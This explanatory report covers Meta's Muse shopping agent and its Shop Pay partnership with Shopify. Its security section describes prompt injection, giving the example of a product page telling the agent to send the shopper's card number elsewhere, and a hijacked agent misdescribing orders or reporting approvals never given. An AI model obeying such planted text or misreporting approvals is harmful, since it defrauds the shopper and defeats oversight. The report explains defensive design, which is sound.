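# Meta's Muse assistant and Shopify checkout: what was announced in September and October 2026, and the dispute over AI agents that buy

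## What Meta and Shopify announced

On 21 September 2026, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, announced that Meta's AI agent, Muse, would be able to pay with Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, at every store on Shopify's platform. Amazon had blocked Muse from Amazon.com the day before. Neither Meta nor Shopify said when the new checkout would be available. When Muse launched, thirteen days before Lütke's announcement, the two companies had given conflicting accounts of how ready the checkout was.

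### Muse, Shopify and Shop Pay

A shopping agent is AI software that finds products and orders them for a person. Beyond recommending a product and linking to the shop, as a chatbot can, it fills the basket, enters the delivery address and pays, normally after the shopper approves the order. Large technology companies only recently began offering this to the general public. According to PPC Land, a trade publication for digital marketers, OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, and Microsoft added one to its Copilot assistant in January 2026.

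Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse on 8 September 2026. In *Introducing Muse*, Meta called it a personal AI agent, meaning that it carries out tasks rather than only answering questions. Users message it in the Muse app, at muse.ai or in WhatsApp. It can send an email, book travel, fill in a form or try to get a bill lowered. It keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval when it needs it, for instance before a purchase. It also remembers what users tell it and makes suggestions unprompted. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

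Each user's Muse runs on its own cloud computer, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM. A separate program on that machine, Sentinel, allows an outgoing action, blocks it or asks the user first. Muse uses an AI model called Muse Spark, which Meta first released in April 2026.

Muse launched only in the United States, on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp, with Meta's AI glasses to follow. Meta gave no date for other countries. Most of Muse is free, but heavier users can buy the Power plan at $20 a month or the Maximum plan at $100, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said he expected "the vast majority of users" to manage with the free tier and that the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue.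 Muse carries no advertising, so a working checkout could matter to Meta's income.

Muse could already buy things at launch without Shop Pay, because Stripe, a payments company, had connected Link, its wallet for shoppers, to the agent. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and for any other shop Link issues a single-use card for the purchase the user has approved. Stripe said this covers businesses "across the internet", which appears to include a great many Shopify stores. Shop Pay would therefore give Muse a second, probably smoother way to pay at stores where it could in principle already shop.

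Shopify sells the software that other businesses, which it calls merchants, use to run their online stores. Each merchant has its own website, brand, prices and stock, and Shopify supplies the checkout, payment processing and dashboard, whereas Amazon gathers its sellers into one shop under its own name. Rijo (2026) reported in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* that merchants sold $119.1 billion of goods through Shopify in the third quarter of 2026, up 29%. Shop Pay, the part of Shopify that shoppers see, stores a card and a delivery address so that someone who has used it at one store can pay at another without typing them in again.

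The announcements use three other terms. Shopify describes Shopify Catalog to developers as a structured database of merchants' products, from which selected apps and AI agents can read prices, options and stock in real time. Agentic Storefronts is the part of the merchant's dashboard that controls which AI services may show and sell a store's products. It got its own page in May 2026, as announced in Shopify's *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin* (2026). The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP, is an open standard that agents and stores use to exchange carts, prices and orders. Google introduced it in January 2026 with Shopify and several large retailers, and Meta and Amazon joined its technical council that April.

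### From 8 September to 1 October

Shopify had plans for checkout on Meta's services before Muse launched. When Shopify extended Agentic Storefronts to more AI services, The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that Shopify had indicated UCP would power checkout in certain Meta experiences and allow one-tap purchases there. In June 2026, Shopify told merchants in *Your products optimized for AI* that customers could pay with Shop Pay in Microsoft's Copilot, and that shopping in Meta's advertisements would "soon" run on UCP. These plans concerned advertisements on Meta's existing services, not a personal agent.

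On 8 September, the day of the launch, Shopify added Meta to the list of AI channels in Agentic Storefronts. The fullest account, *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* by Purva (2026), a writer for the marketing-analytics firm Vaizle, describes two parts to the change. The first is discovery, in which Muse searches Shopify Catalog for matching products when somebody asks it to shop. The second is what Shopify calls direct checkout, which lets the shopper complete a purchase inside the AI service without visiting the merchant's website. A merchant can switch off direct checkout and stay in the catalogue, in which case Muse sends the shopper to the store's own site to pay.

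Product discovery seems to have worked from the start. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reports that a single default setting shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day, and nobody in the coverage disputes this.

According to Purva, Shopify described buying in the Muse app with Shop Pay as available, while Meta wrote on the same day that "Shop Pay is coming soon as another way to pay". RetailBoss' short news item on the announcement, *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*, also uses the present tense: the agent searches Shopify Catalog "and supports purchases in the app with Shop Pay". But Purva and RetailBoss both paraphrase Shopify, and RetailBoss presents its sentence as a description of a shopping flow, which a company might also write about a feature it was about to switch on. The claim that Shopify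 explicitly called the feature available therefore rests on Purva's reading.

Little more happened in public until 20 September, when Amazon blocked Muse from its site, citing its terms of use and security risks. On 21 September Lütke announced on X that Shopify was partnering with Muse "to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores", meaning checkout that an AI agent can complete for the shopper. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, added in a separate post that the partnership would make it easier to find products and pay for them in Muse. *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the two events together, as does most of the coverage since. Their timing is weak evidence that one caused the other, because both Meta and Shopify had already named Shop Pay in connection with Muse on 8 September.

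Because of that earlier mention, Lütke's post was less new than it looked. A reader who had followed the launch already knew that Muse searched Shopify's catalogue and that Shop Pay either worked or soon would. Lütke added the scope, "all Shopify stores", and a public commitment from the head of the company. Investors still treated the post as news. Shopify's shares rose 8%, part of a two-day rally, according to Holloway (2026), in *Shopify shares jump 8% as Meta's Muse AI agent adds Shop Pay*.

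Holloway wrote as though Muse had already gained the new checkout. A day earlier, Hutchinson had written that the agent "will be able to make purchases". Albu (2026), in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*, also described the checkout as a future feature and noted that neither company had given a timeline. The difference is easy to miss in a headline, and some readers probably came away that week believing the feature was live.

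Another product with a similar name, Muse for Small Business, was released on 29 September. Cross (2026) reported in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* that it lets a business owner connect Muse to Shopify, the accounting software QuickBooks, the messaging service Slack and Stripe to automate routine work. The merchant gives Muse instructions, and the Shopify connection does not let a shopper pay for anything. The release is therefore not evidence that Shop Pay had arrived in the consumer agent.

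On 1 October, the trade press still described the checkout as a future feature. Kitson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, wrote that the partnership was "intended to make it possible" for the agent to handle the whole payment process. The article appeared ten days after Lütke's post and more than three weeks after Shopify had apparently called the feature available, so it is hard to reconcile with Holloway's version. It credits the publication Emerce and may therefore be a few days behind events, but it cannot be far behind, since it covers both the Amazon block and Lütke's announcement.

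### How both companies could have been right on 8 September

The most likely explanation is that Shopify and Meta were writing for different people. Shopify was telling merchants what had changed in their dashboards, where a Meta channel with a setting for direct checkout did appear that day. From Shopify's side, the sale could go ahead. Meta was writing for the app's users, who care whether a Shop Pay button works when they want to pay. Both companies described their own part correctly if Shopify had finished its work and Meta had not yet switched on the rest.

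Some technical evidence supports this. About three hours after the launch, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas published an analysis of the code in Muse's app, which PPC Land summarised. Kaziukėnas found a purchase route for Shopify stores, separate from the one for Link, and judged that it was "most likely" Shop Pay running over UCP. Shopify tells developers that its storefronts publish a profile listing the functions each store supports, which any agent using UCP can read. Much of the necessary software therefore seems to have been in place by launch. But software companies routinely ship code for features they have not turned on, and PPC Land's summary of the analysis describes no completed Shop Pay purchase.

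Another possibility is that the feature worked for only some users. Meta wrote that Muse was "rolling out", and companies often release a function to a small share of accounts first. Shopify would then have been describing what those accounts could do, and Meta what the general public could expect. Albu's article is consistent with this, since the timeline it describes as missing is for when the checkout "will be available to all Muse users", though that may just be a turn of phrase. No named source describes a limited group of users who had the feature, so this reading has less support than the first.

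Alternatively, the two companies may have meant different things by Shop Pay. Meta mentioned it right after Link, as "another way to pay". Link is a wallet that the user connects once, and Muse can then spend from it at many kinds of shops. Shopify described something narrower, the last step in buying a product that Muse had found in Shopify Catalog. In theory, Shop Pay could have worked for those purchases but not as a general wallet. However, Meta had strong reason to advertise any checkout that worked on launch day, and its post describes Link at some length without describing any Shopify purchase.

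The Shop Pay integration may also have been delayed in the final days before launch, with only one of the two companies correcting the post it had drafted in advance. From the outside, this would look much the same as the first explanation.

Where the statements conflict, Meta's deserves more weight on what a shopper could do in the app on 8 September. Meta runs the app, and it marked one of the ways to pay as unfinished even though it stood to gain from listing more of them. Lütke's post supports Meta's account, because it would be odd to announce a partnership "to enable" something that customers had been using for two weeks. Companies do sometimes announce the same thing twice, though, particularly in a week when a competitor has just done the opposite.

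### What "all Shopify stores" covers, and what the companies kept to themselves

Lütke's "all" is broader than the conditions Shopify had published for Meta's direct checkout. According to Purva, direct checkout was available only to customers in the United States, and merchants had to sell there and meet Shopify's eligibility requirements. Direct checkout did not support subscriptions, bundles, products that buyers customise, or products sold only to other businesses. Under those rules, Muse could not have completed a typical order from a Shopify coffee roaster that sells mainly by monthly subscription.

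The two are consistent if "all" means every store that qualifies, as it usually does in company announcements. But "agentic checkout", the term Lütke used, is broader than direct checkout. It also covers an agent completing an order on the merchant's own website and paying with Shop Pay, where the exclusions for purchases made inside Muse might not apply. If Lütke meant this, the 21 September announcement extended what Shopify had offered on 8 September, and it would reach merchants who had switched direct checkout off. His post supports either reading. The difference is considerable for merchants because, on the second reading, the dashboard setting would control where Muse pays but no longer whether it can.

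The phrase leaves out some sellers. The Paypers reported that Shopify's Agentic plan also lets brands that run their stores on other companies' software add their products to Shopify Catalog. Muse might find such a brand's products in the catalogue, but the brand's shop is not a Shopify store, so Lütke's statement does not cover paying there.

Hutchinson also wrote that the deal would let Muse negotiate prices for its users, but Lütke's sentence includes nothing about negotiation. Meta had said at launch that Muse could negotiate, and gave as examples a better price for a used car and a lower bill. People already haggle over both, but an order from an online store with fixed prices is not obviously negotiable. It would be unwise to count negotiation among the things announced until Shopify or Meta describes how a merchant would take part.

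Albu found that Meta and Shopify had published no financial terms, and Holloway also described the structure of the deal as undisclosed. Shopify may pay Meta for each order, Meta may pay for access to the catalogue, or no money may pass between them. Wang's remark to Axios about commerce revenue is a reason to watch for per-order payments to Meta, though Wang made it before Lütke's announcement and did not mention Shopify. According to Purva, Shopify charges merchants its standard payment-processing fees on orders through Meta's direct checkout, with no additional selling fee. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* also bind merchants who have the Meta channel switched on to an addendum to Meta's seller agreement.

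### Whether Shop Pay works in Muse now

In the latest report found on whether the checkout had launched, dated 1 October 2026, Kitson wrote that it was still coming "soon". Meta or Shopify may well have switched it on between then and early December, because a new way to pay can appear in an app without a press release. The lack of a later report is therefore poor evidence that the checkout hasn't launched.

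Shopify's third-quarter results, published at the start of November, show little about how many purchases shoppers complete inside Muse. Rijo reported that orders reaching merchants through AI services had grown 3.3-fold but were still a small share of Shopify's total sales. Muse had been out for about three weeks when the quarter ended on 30 September, and the growth figure does not separate it from ChatGPT, Copilot and the other services that show Shopify's products. Even a separate figure for Muse would not be enough, because Shopify's reports to merchants combine orders that shoppers complete inside an AI service with orders they complete on the store's website after following a link. Sales credited to Meta could therefore rise without any Shop Pay purchases in the app.

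If the feature is live, the published conditions suggest it is available to shoppers in the United States. Muse launched only there, and Shopify limited Meta's direct checkout to customers there. Merchants can be based elsewhere as long as they are willing to sell to the United States. Neither company had given a date for shoppers in other countries.

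## How Muse completes a purchase

When a shopper in the United States asks Muse for running shoes at around $80, Muse has to find options, choose a pair, get the shopper's approval, and send the store an address and a way to pay. Meta has described much of what happens on its own side, but most of what outsiders know about how the order reaches the store comes from Juozas Kaziukėnas's launch-day analysis of the app's code.

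According to PPC Land, Kaziukėnas found that Muse has three checkout routes. In browser mode, Muse uses the store's web pages as a person would and types card details into the form. In the Shopify route, Muse and the store exchange structured data through programming interfaces (APIs). The Link route uses Stripe's wallet at sites that already take payments through Stripe. Muse moves to a more automated route when the store's software supports one.

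Kaziukėnas read the client code, which runs on the shopper's phone or in their browser, while Muse itself runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. Client code is good evidence of which screens and choices Meta had built, but weaker evidence of what the cloud computer does after the shopper presses a button. That may be why Kaziukėnas hedged about the Shopify route. Meta's launch post is consistent with the analysis, since it mentions Link, a browser that fills in forms, and Shop Pay as a coming addition.

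### Finding and choosing the shoes

Muse can look for the shoes on the open web or in Shopify Catalog. Kaziukėnas described browsing the web as slow and fragile but possible almost anywhere, and Shopify Catalog as exact and universal. "Universal" presumably means across Shopify's merchants, not all online shops.

The two methods can give different results even for a pair of shoes. On a web page, the $80 in large type may apply to only one colour, and the page may not show that size 10 has sold out until someone clicks on it. Muse has to work this out from a layout designed for people. A catalogue entry gives the price, options and stock as separate fields, so Muse can rule out every pair that isn't available in size 10 before comparing the rest. The catalogue is only as accurate as the merchant's stock records, though, and a pair can sell out between the search and the payment.

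Muse may already have the shopper's size, because Meta designed it to act on details a person has mentioned only once. Meta did not explain in its launch post how Muse ranks pairs or how many it shows before proposing one.

Muse does this searching without the shopper's approval. Meta described the design in *How We Designed Muse*, a post by Mona Sarantakos with Christine Awad published alongside the launch. According to PPC Land's summary of the post, ordinary browsing goes ahead by default, and Muse stops only for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying for shoes.

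### The computer that Muse buys from

Muse's cloud computer has to hold both the shopper's credentials and an AI agent that reads web pages written by strangers. This combination is dangerous because a page could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an AI agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A page selling shoes, for example, could include an instruction to send the shopper's card number to another address.

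Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, describes Muse as having "two isolated security domains on one box". One domain, the runtime cell, contains the agent's software, the shopper's working files and the tools that Muse runs. More sensitive data and the security programs are outside it. Meta expects the cell to process untrusted material and designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack.

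The separation relies on standard Linux features. Even if the agent gains full control of the cell, it has only an unprivileged user's rights on the machine around it. The cell also lacks the permissions that programs need to inspect other programs' memory and to change network settings. Without them, a hijacked agent should find it harder to read a card number from another program or to send data around the checks on outgoing traffic.

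Two of those checks work separately from the agent. One is a set of models and classifiers that inspects the inputs and outputs of Muse's main AI model for prompt injection and other threats. The other, Sentinel, compares each outgoing action with existing permissions and asks the user when it finds no match, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

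Axios reported that users can grant read and write permission separately, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Searching for shoes therefore counts as reading and ordering them as writing, even on the same website. Sentinel can stop an order from leaving the machine, but Meta's description does not suggest that it checks whether the shoes are a sensible choice.

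The credential store handles the card details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them, including passwords that a person types into the browser. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults that take the place of the real details. A surrogate token stands in for the card number, so the agent can ask to pay with a particular card without handling its number. Sheasha's diagram of the system puts the credential services outside the runtime cell, which suggests that a program outside the cell supplies the real number when a payment needs it.

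The card is hidden from Muse, but not necessarily from Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, vice-president of engineering for consumer products at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged that Meta could technically look inside a user's machine, although its policies forbid this. Meta plans a later version, Muse Confidential VM, that would encrypt the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Meta's design does not establish how well these protections work in practice.

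### What the shopper approves

Once Muse has chosen a pair of shoes, the shopper sees an approval card with the choices Allow and Deny. Kaziukėnas found that every checkout route shows one before it proceeds. Meta's designers insisted on cards with explicit buttons because they judged conversation insufficient for this step. Pressing Allow is much harder to misread than a chat reply like "sounds good", which could mean that the shopper likes the shoes or that Muse should buy them.

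Singleton has said that the approval request also goes directly to the user, bypassing the AI model, to protect against prompt injection. If the model passed the request along, a hijacked agent could ask the shopper to approve $80 shoes while it ordered something else, or could report an approval that the shopper never gave. The protection is weaker if the agent supplies the product name and price shown on the card, because a hijacked agent could still describe the order wrongly.

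Meta deliberately limits the number of cards. Its executives told Axios that asking about every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively. The consumer-technology site Techlicious reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts. That rate doesn't show how many approvals were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. A programmer may also face dozens of prompts in an afternoon, while a shopper probably looks more carefully at a single card showing a price.

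The price on the card may be lower than the total the shopper pays. If the store charges $6 for delivery and sales tax is $6.40, the $80 shoes cost $92.40. Stripe says users paying with Link approve the transaction total in the chat, which should mean the $92.40. But many online stores calculate delivery and tax only after they have an address. With those stores, Muse must either share the shopper's address before the shopper agrees to buy, or ask for approval at $80 and risk a higher charge.

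The first order of events is more likely with Link, given Stripe's wording. It slightly reduces privacy, because a shopper who presses Deny at $92.40 may already have left a name and address with the store. Many stores send reminder emails to people who abandon a checkout at that stage. For the other two routes, Kaziukėnas found that the card appears before the route "proceeds," which fits either order.

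For now, Meta says that Muse checks with the person before making a purchase, and Stripe says that shoppers approve every purchase with Link. Shopify's policy, as PPC Land describes it, also requires agents that buy for people to include human review. In theory, though, a permission that lasts for a period could let Muse reorder the same shoes every six months without asking.

### Browser mode

If the shoe store has no interface for agents, Muse opens the store's website, puts the shoes in the basket and goes to the checkout page. It fills in the name, email address, delivery address and card details, then places the order. The store receives the same information it would get from a person. If a payment company supplies the card form, as is common, the card number goes to that company and the store may never hold it.

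Link can supply a single-use card, so the shopper's own card isn't required. The Link route Kaziukėnas describes covers only sites already on Stripe, so Muse must have another way to give the card to other stores, presumably by typing it into a form. Many purchases therefore probably use both browser mode and Link, with browser mode placing the order and Link supplying the card. The store or its payment company then sees a card number that can't be used after the sale.

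Browser mode reaches the most stores but probably fails the most often. A redesign can move a button, a pop-up can cover the form, or the shopper's bank can ask for a code that only the shopper has. Some stores require an account, which is one reason for the planned support for 1Password, a password manager. The most awkward errors happen near the end. If the page freezes after Muse presses the order button, Muse has to check whether the store took the order before trying again, or the shopper may get a duplicate order.

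Stores may also block Muse. Kaziukėnas expected that "most website operators will just outright block" agents that browse their sites, and Amazon did so twelve days after the launch. Brent W Peterson, who writes about commerce by AI agents, commented on Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". The two look alike because Muse's browser mode uses a page meant for people, which has no check for whether the visitor is a person.

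A newer technique, WebMCP, may make browser purchases more reliable. It lets a web page offer an agent a list of functions, such as setting the delivery address, so the agent doesn't have to find the right form field. Google proposed it in May 2026 and began a trial in its Chrome browser. On 28 September, a week after Tobi Lütke announced the partnership with Muse, Shopify added WebMCP to its checkout.

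*Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that agents in a shopper's browser could previously search a Shopify store and fill a cart. They can now also read the checkout, change the address or shipping option, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* (Loupia, 2026) adds that the change includes Shop Pay and that the shopper still gives final approval.

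This could help Muse buy the shoes from a Shopify store even if the dedicated Shopify route is unavailable. It would also reduce some of the guesswork by giving Muse the exact delivery options and total. But McSaveney and Loupia describe agents in the shopper's own browser, whereas Muse's browser runs on its cloud computer. Neither Meta nor Shopify has publicly connected WebMCP with Muse.

### The Shopify route and UCP

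If Kaziukėnas was right about the Shopify route, it carries Shop Pay payments over UCP, the shared standard for agents and stores. UCP's January 2026 specification describes how such a purchase works between any agent and store that support it.

The store first publishes a profile, a small file at a fixed address on its website that lists the functions and payment methods it supports. The agent's operator has a profile too, and the purchase uses the functions and payment methods that both profiles list. The agent then sends the product's identifier and the quantity to open a checkout session, which serves as the cart. For the running shoes, the identifier would point to one particular model, colour and size.

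The store replies with a price of 8,000 cents ($80) and a status marking the session as incomplete, because it has no delivery address yet. When the agent sends an address, the store returns the delivery options and what each costs. The agent picks one, and the store recalculates the total with tax, which comes to $92.40. The agent does none of this arithmetic, and the store remains responsible for the total, just as it would be on its own website. The agent can show the shopper the total before payment.

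The store lists the payment methods it accepts, which UCP calls payment handlers. These can include Shop Pay and Google Pay. The agent gets a credential from the wallet and sends it with the request to complete the session. The credential is usually a token that stands for the card, so the agent doesn't need to see the card itself. The store passes the token to its payment processor and, if the charge succeeds, returns an order number.

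UCP can require the shopper to act at two points. If the store needs something the agent can't supply, it marks the session as requiring escalation and links to its own checkout, where the shopper can finish the order. A product that needs an age check might cause this. The January specification also requires the shopper to confirm the final purchase in a trusted interface, unless the agent and the store both support an extension that carries the shopper's signed authorisation. Muse's approval card could serve as that interface.

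These steps describe UCP in general. Muse probably uses UCP too, since Shopify helped develop it and would have little reason to build Meta a different system. The other evidence is Kaziukėnas's reading of the code, Shopify's earlier plans to use UCP for shopping in Meta's advertisements, and Meta's seat on the protocol's technical council. However, Meta's launch announcement does not mention UCP, and nobody has published a record of a real Muse order going through these steps.

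If the inference is right, buying the shoes this way would expose less information than browser mode does. Shop Pay already stores the card, so Muse would pass a token and the merchant would receive an ordinary paid order with a name and delivery address. Shopify would also know which AI service the order came from, because it sorts these services into channels in the merchant's dashboard.

The purchase could fail if the shoes are out of stock in that size or the merchant has switched off direct checkout. Shop Pay would also need to confirm that the person messaging Muse owns the Shop Pay account. UCP includes a way to link a shopper's accounts, but neither company has explained how a Muse user would link theirs.

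Lütke may have been referring to WebMCP when he announced "agentic checkout with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores". The phrase fits the 28 September change fairly well, since that change covered Shop Pay and, according to McSaveney, applied to every online store on Shopify without any action from merchants. The two projects may also have finished around the same time by coincidence. A separate route over UCP remains the more likely basis for the partnership, because Kaziukėnas saw Shopify code in the app three weeks earlier.

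### How many stores can take a UCP order

Four months after Google introduced UCP, few websites appeared to support it. PPC Land reports that in May 2026 Originality.ai, a company that scans websites, found UCP files on 26 public sites out of more than three million.

The figure is hard to reconcile with Shopify's statement to developers that its storefronts publish UCP profiles, because Shopify has far more than 26 stores. Shopify may have turned on the profiles after May, or the scan may have missed them by checking other addresses. Either way, 26 is a poor estimate of how many stores Muse could reach through Shopify today. It is better evidence that hardly any businesses had added UCP support themselves, and that adoption depends on large platforms adding it for their merchants.

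Google has since extended UCP to hotel bookings and food delivery, and to Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. It has also moved the checkout from AI Mode, its conversational search, into standard search results. These expansions don't show how many stores have adopted the protocol, and PPC Land saw no sign that order volume had grown with them.

A store that supports UCP may still refuse an order from a particular agent. Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, wrote in the comments on Kaziukėnas's post that Shopify must first approve an agent for UCP access, and each merchant's own system must then accept it. If so, anyone could read a store's profile, but only agents with both approvals could place an order. Uppal concluded that, in practice, only the largest platform operators get access.

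Uppal's description comes from a comment thread, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what happened with Meta. A small developer would have to persuade Shopify and then thousands of merchants. Meta had Shopify's approval, and the default setting that Manic described had already enrolled eligible merchants, so for an agent in Meta's position, a merchant's approval may mean only that the merchant hasn't objected.

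### Paying with Link

Once a shopper connects a Link account, Muse can use a card or other payment method saved there at any of the more than one million businesses that accept Link. Stripe says Link has over 300 million users worldwide, but it announced the Muse connection only for consumers in the United States.

For the running shoes, the shopper approves $92.40 in the chat and Link authorises the payment. The store gets the delivery details and a payment through a service it already uses. The real card number stays with Link, so Muse doesn't handle it and Meta's cloud computer doesn't need to store it. If the shopper saved the card in Muse itself, the credentials would be on a machine that Meta could technically open.

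The single-use card for other shops gives similar protection, but it could also interfere with legitimate sales. Link limits the card to the approved purchase, so a dishonest store could not use it again. But if a store sends the shoes and a pair of socks separately and charges for each parcel, the second charge might fail. The card might also be refused if the delivery price rises after approval. That is safer for the shopper, but Muse would have to ask for approval again. Stripe's announcement doesn't describe how Link handles either case.

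### The receipt and a return

After the purchase, Muse should have its own record of the order, since Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. According to PPC Land's summary of the design post, tapping Muse's avatar opens an activity log and a list of the permissions the shopper has approved. The store will normally also email a confirmation to the address Muse entered.

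UCP lets the store send the agent updates about shipping, returns and refunds as they happen. After a browser purchase, Muse would instead have to check the store's tracking page or, if the shopper has given it access, read the shopper's email.

If the shoes don't fit, Muse could fill in the store's return form or, after asking permission, email the store's customer service. The store would then refund the original payment method. If that was a single-use card, the issuer usually passes the refund to the account behind it, because the card no longer works.

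Link's purchase protections may cover costs that the store doesn't. Meta called Muse the first AI agent the protections cover. For purchases that qualify, they apply to loss, damage, later price cuts and returns, at no extra cost. If the store charges for return postage, or cuts the price to $65 a few days later, the shopper may have a claim. Cover Genius, an insurance business, reviews what the buyer submits and decides whether the claim qualifies.

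PPC Land found these limits for each claim on Link's help page:

| Protection | Most it pays per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | £500 |
| No-fee returns | £250 |
| Price protection | £500 |
| Refund guarantee | £1,000 |

The shoes cost far less than any of these limits, but it is unclear whether the cover applies to this order at all. The limits are in pounds, although Muse launched in the United States, and according to a banner on the page, the feature was not available in the reader's region. The page may adapt to the visitor's location and show American shoppers different terms. Meta also promised a "return guarantee", while the page offers a "refund guarantee", and the two might not pay out in the same circumstances.

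Manga (2026) reported in November, in *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?*, that Muse had since launched in the United Kingdom. Limits in pounds would make sense for shoppers there only if they can connect Link to Muse, which Stripe had announced only for Americans. Shoppers in either country may want to read Link's terms for their region before counting on a free return.

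## The case for letting Muse buy: Shopify, Meta and their partners

Shopify supported selling through AI agents well before Muse existed. In its December announcement of Agentic Storefronts, Shopify (2025) called AI chat "the next frontier for commerce" and promised to put its merchants there. Tobi Lütke said the company was making every store "agent-ready by default". Meta argues that Muse works for the shopper who set it up and asks that person before it spends. Together, these arguments make a fairly good case for letting Muse buy, although it is stronger for purchases through Shopify's own interfaces than for those Muse makes by clicking through a store's website.

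### Being wherever people shop

In the same announcement, Vanessa Lee, Shopify's vice-president of product, said new ways of shopping were appearing every few weeks, and "we'll make sure Shopify merchants are there and show up strong". Someone who sells handmade belts can't build and maintain separate connections to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Muse. Shopify can build each connection once and let the seller switch channels on or off in the dashboard.

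By June 2026, Shopify expected the number of such channels to grow much faster. Shopify's *Selling everything, everywhere, all at once* (2026) argues that AI has made software so cheap to write that anyone can build an app with shopping in it, and that shoppers will soon expect to buy wherever they are. If so, a shared catalogue and protocol will matter more to merchants than any single partnership, including the one with Meta.

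A store that stays out can also lose sales without knowing it. If Muse searches Shopify Catalog for running shoes and the store isn't listed, the shopper may buy from a competitor. CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* reported that Muse had reached the top of the App Store and that some retail experts saw a "natural evolution from search". Few shops would choose to be missing from Google. But an App Store ranking doesn't show how many orders Muse places, and Muse may not recommend a store even if it is listed. According to Purva, Shopify warns merchants that AI services can reorder its search results using their own logic.

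Shopify also argues that agents shop better with its data than with web pages. Catalog works out a product's category, gathers its colours and sizes into one entry, and groups identical items so that shoppers don't see duplicates. Shopify says AI searches that use Catalog lead to purchases at twice the rate of searches that use data scraped from web pages. Some advantage is plausible, since agents can easily misread a web page. Its size is harder to trust, because Shopify didn't explain how it made the comparison and the AI services that use Catalog may attract people who are readier to buy.

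Its two examples of merchants who have benefited have similar problems. Omnilux, which sells red-light therapy masks, made 3.2% of its revenue through AI channels in March 2026. Cozy Earth, a bedding brand, said its revenue from AI channels had risen twentyfold in a year, which could mean from $1,000 a month to $20,000. Both figures predate Muse, and neither separates new customers from people who would have bought anyway, which is probably what a merchant deciding about Muse would most like to know.

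### An agent that works for the shopper

According to PPC Land, Muse's system prompt, the standing instructions Meta gives the model, begins with "Your purpose is to make your user's life better". Meta makes a similar case in public. At launch, Mark Zuckerberg told users that they choose which services Muse can reach and can disconnect them at any time, The National (2026) reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said users were in control of "what it can access".

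The approval card gives shoppers the same control over each purchase. According to Juozas Kaziukėnas's analysis of the app, shoppers who don't want Muse to pay can decline its three checkout routes and finish on the store's own website. Meta gives business owners similar control over their advertising spending. Cross reports that ad campaigns created through Muse stay paused until the owner activates them by hand.

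Meta's launch post implies, without saying so, that a store should sell to Muse as it would to a friend the customer had sent to buy a pair of shoes. A store that turns Muse away may be turning away a customer who has agreed to the price and is ready to pay. The approval step also helps the store, since a buyer who has seen the total is probably less likely to dispute the charge later.

The comparison to a friend is limited, because a friend doesn't usually work for a company that sells advertising to competing shops. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. But it lets people opt out of having their interactions with Muse used to train its AI models, which suggests that it trains on them by default. The National also noted that critics had faulted Meta's earlier products for lacking the safety, security and privacy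 that Kaplan promised. A shopper's permission covers only the shopper's side of the sale, and Meta has said much less about why a store should have to agree.

### What changes in browser mode

For merchants, the two companies' combined case is that the shopper has chosen the agent and approves the order, the merchant's own checkout rules still apply, and the merchant receives the order and the customer's details. An order from Muse should therefore be worth about as much to the merchant as any other. How well this argument holds up depends partly on how Muse places the order.

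The shopper chooses the same agent on every route, but the merchant may not be able to identify it. An order through Shopify's direct checkout reaches the merchant with Meta's name attached, whereas in browser mode Muse may look like an ordinary visitor or, to a suspicious merchant, like a bot.

Shopify says that any service using the UCP protocol incorporates a merchant's own checkout rules, discounts and customisations. If a shoe store takes 10% off a second pair, the store's system should therefore return the discounted total to Muse, which needs no information about the offer.

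But browser mode doesn't bypass those rules either, because Muse uses the merchant's own checkout page, which applies the discount. Browser mode may also handle some orders that Meta's direct checkout can't, such as subscriptions and bundles. However, Muse has to interpret the page correctly, and it might miss a condition that the merchant wrote for human readers, such as a ban on returning sale items.

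Browser mode can also get around a merchant's decision about agents. A merchant who turns Meta off in Agentic Storefronts closes the catalogue and direct checkout to Muse, but Shopify does not indicate that the setting also blocks Muse's browser from the store's website. The merchant would need another way to block the browser, so Shopify's promise of control depends on agents using the routes it provides.

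The merchant gets the order whether Muse buys through Agentic Storefronts or in browser mode. Shopify says that with Agentic Storefronts the merchant remains the merchant of record, the seller responsible for the transaction, and keeps "full ownership of the customer relationship". In browser mode the merchant is also the seller and gets the usual customer details. But without a label showing that an agent placed the order, the merchant can't tell how many of its sales come through Muse or whether customers who use Muse return more shoes than others do.

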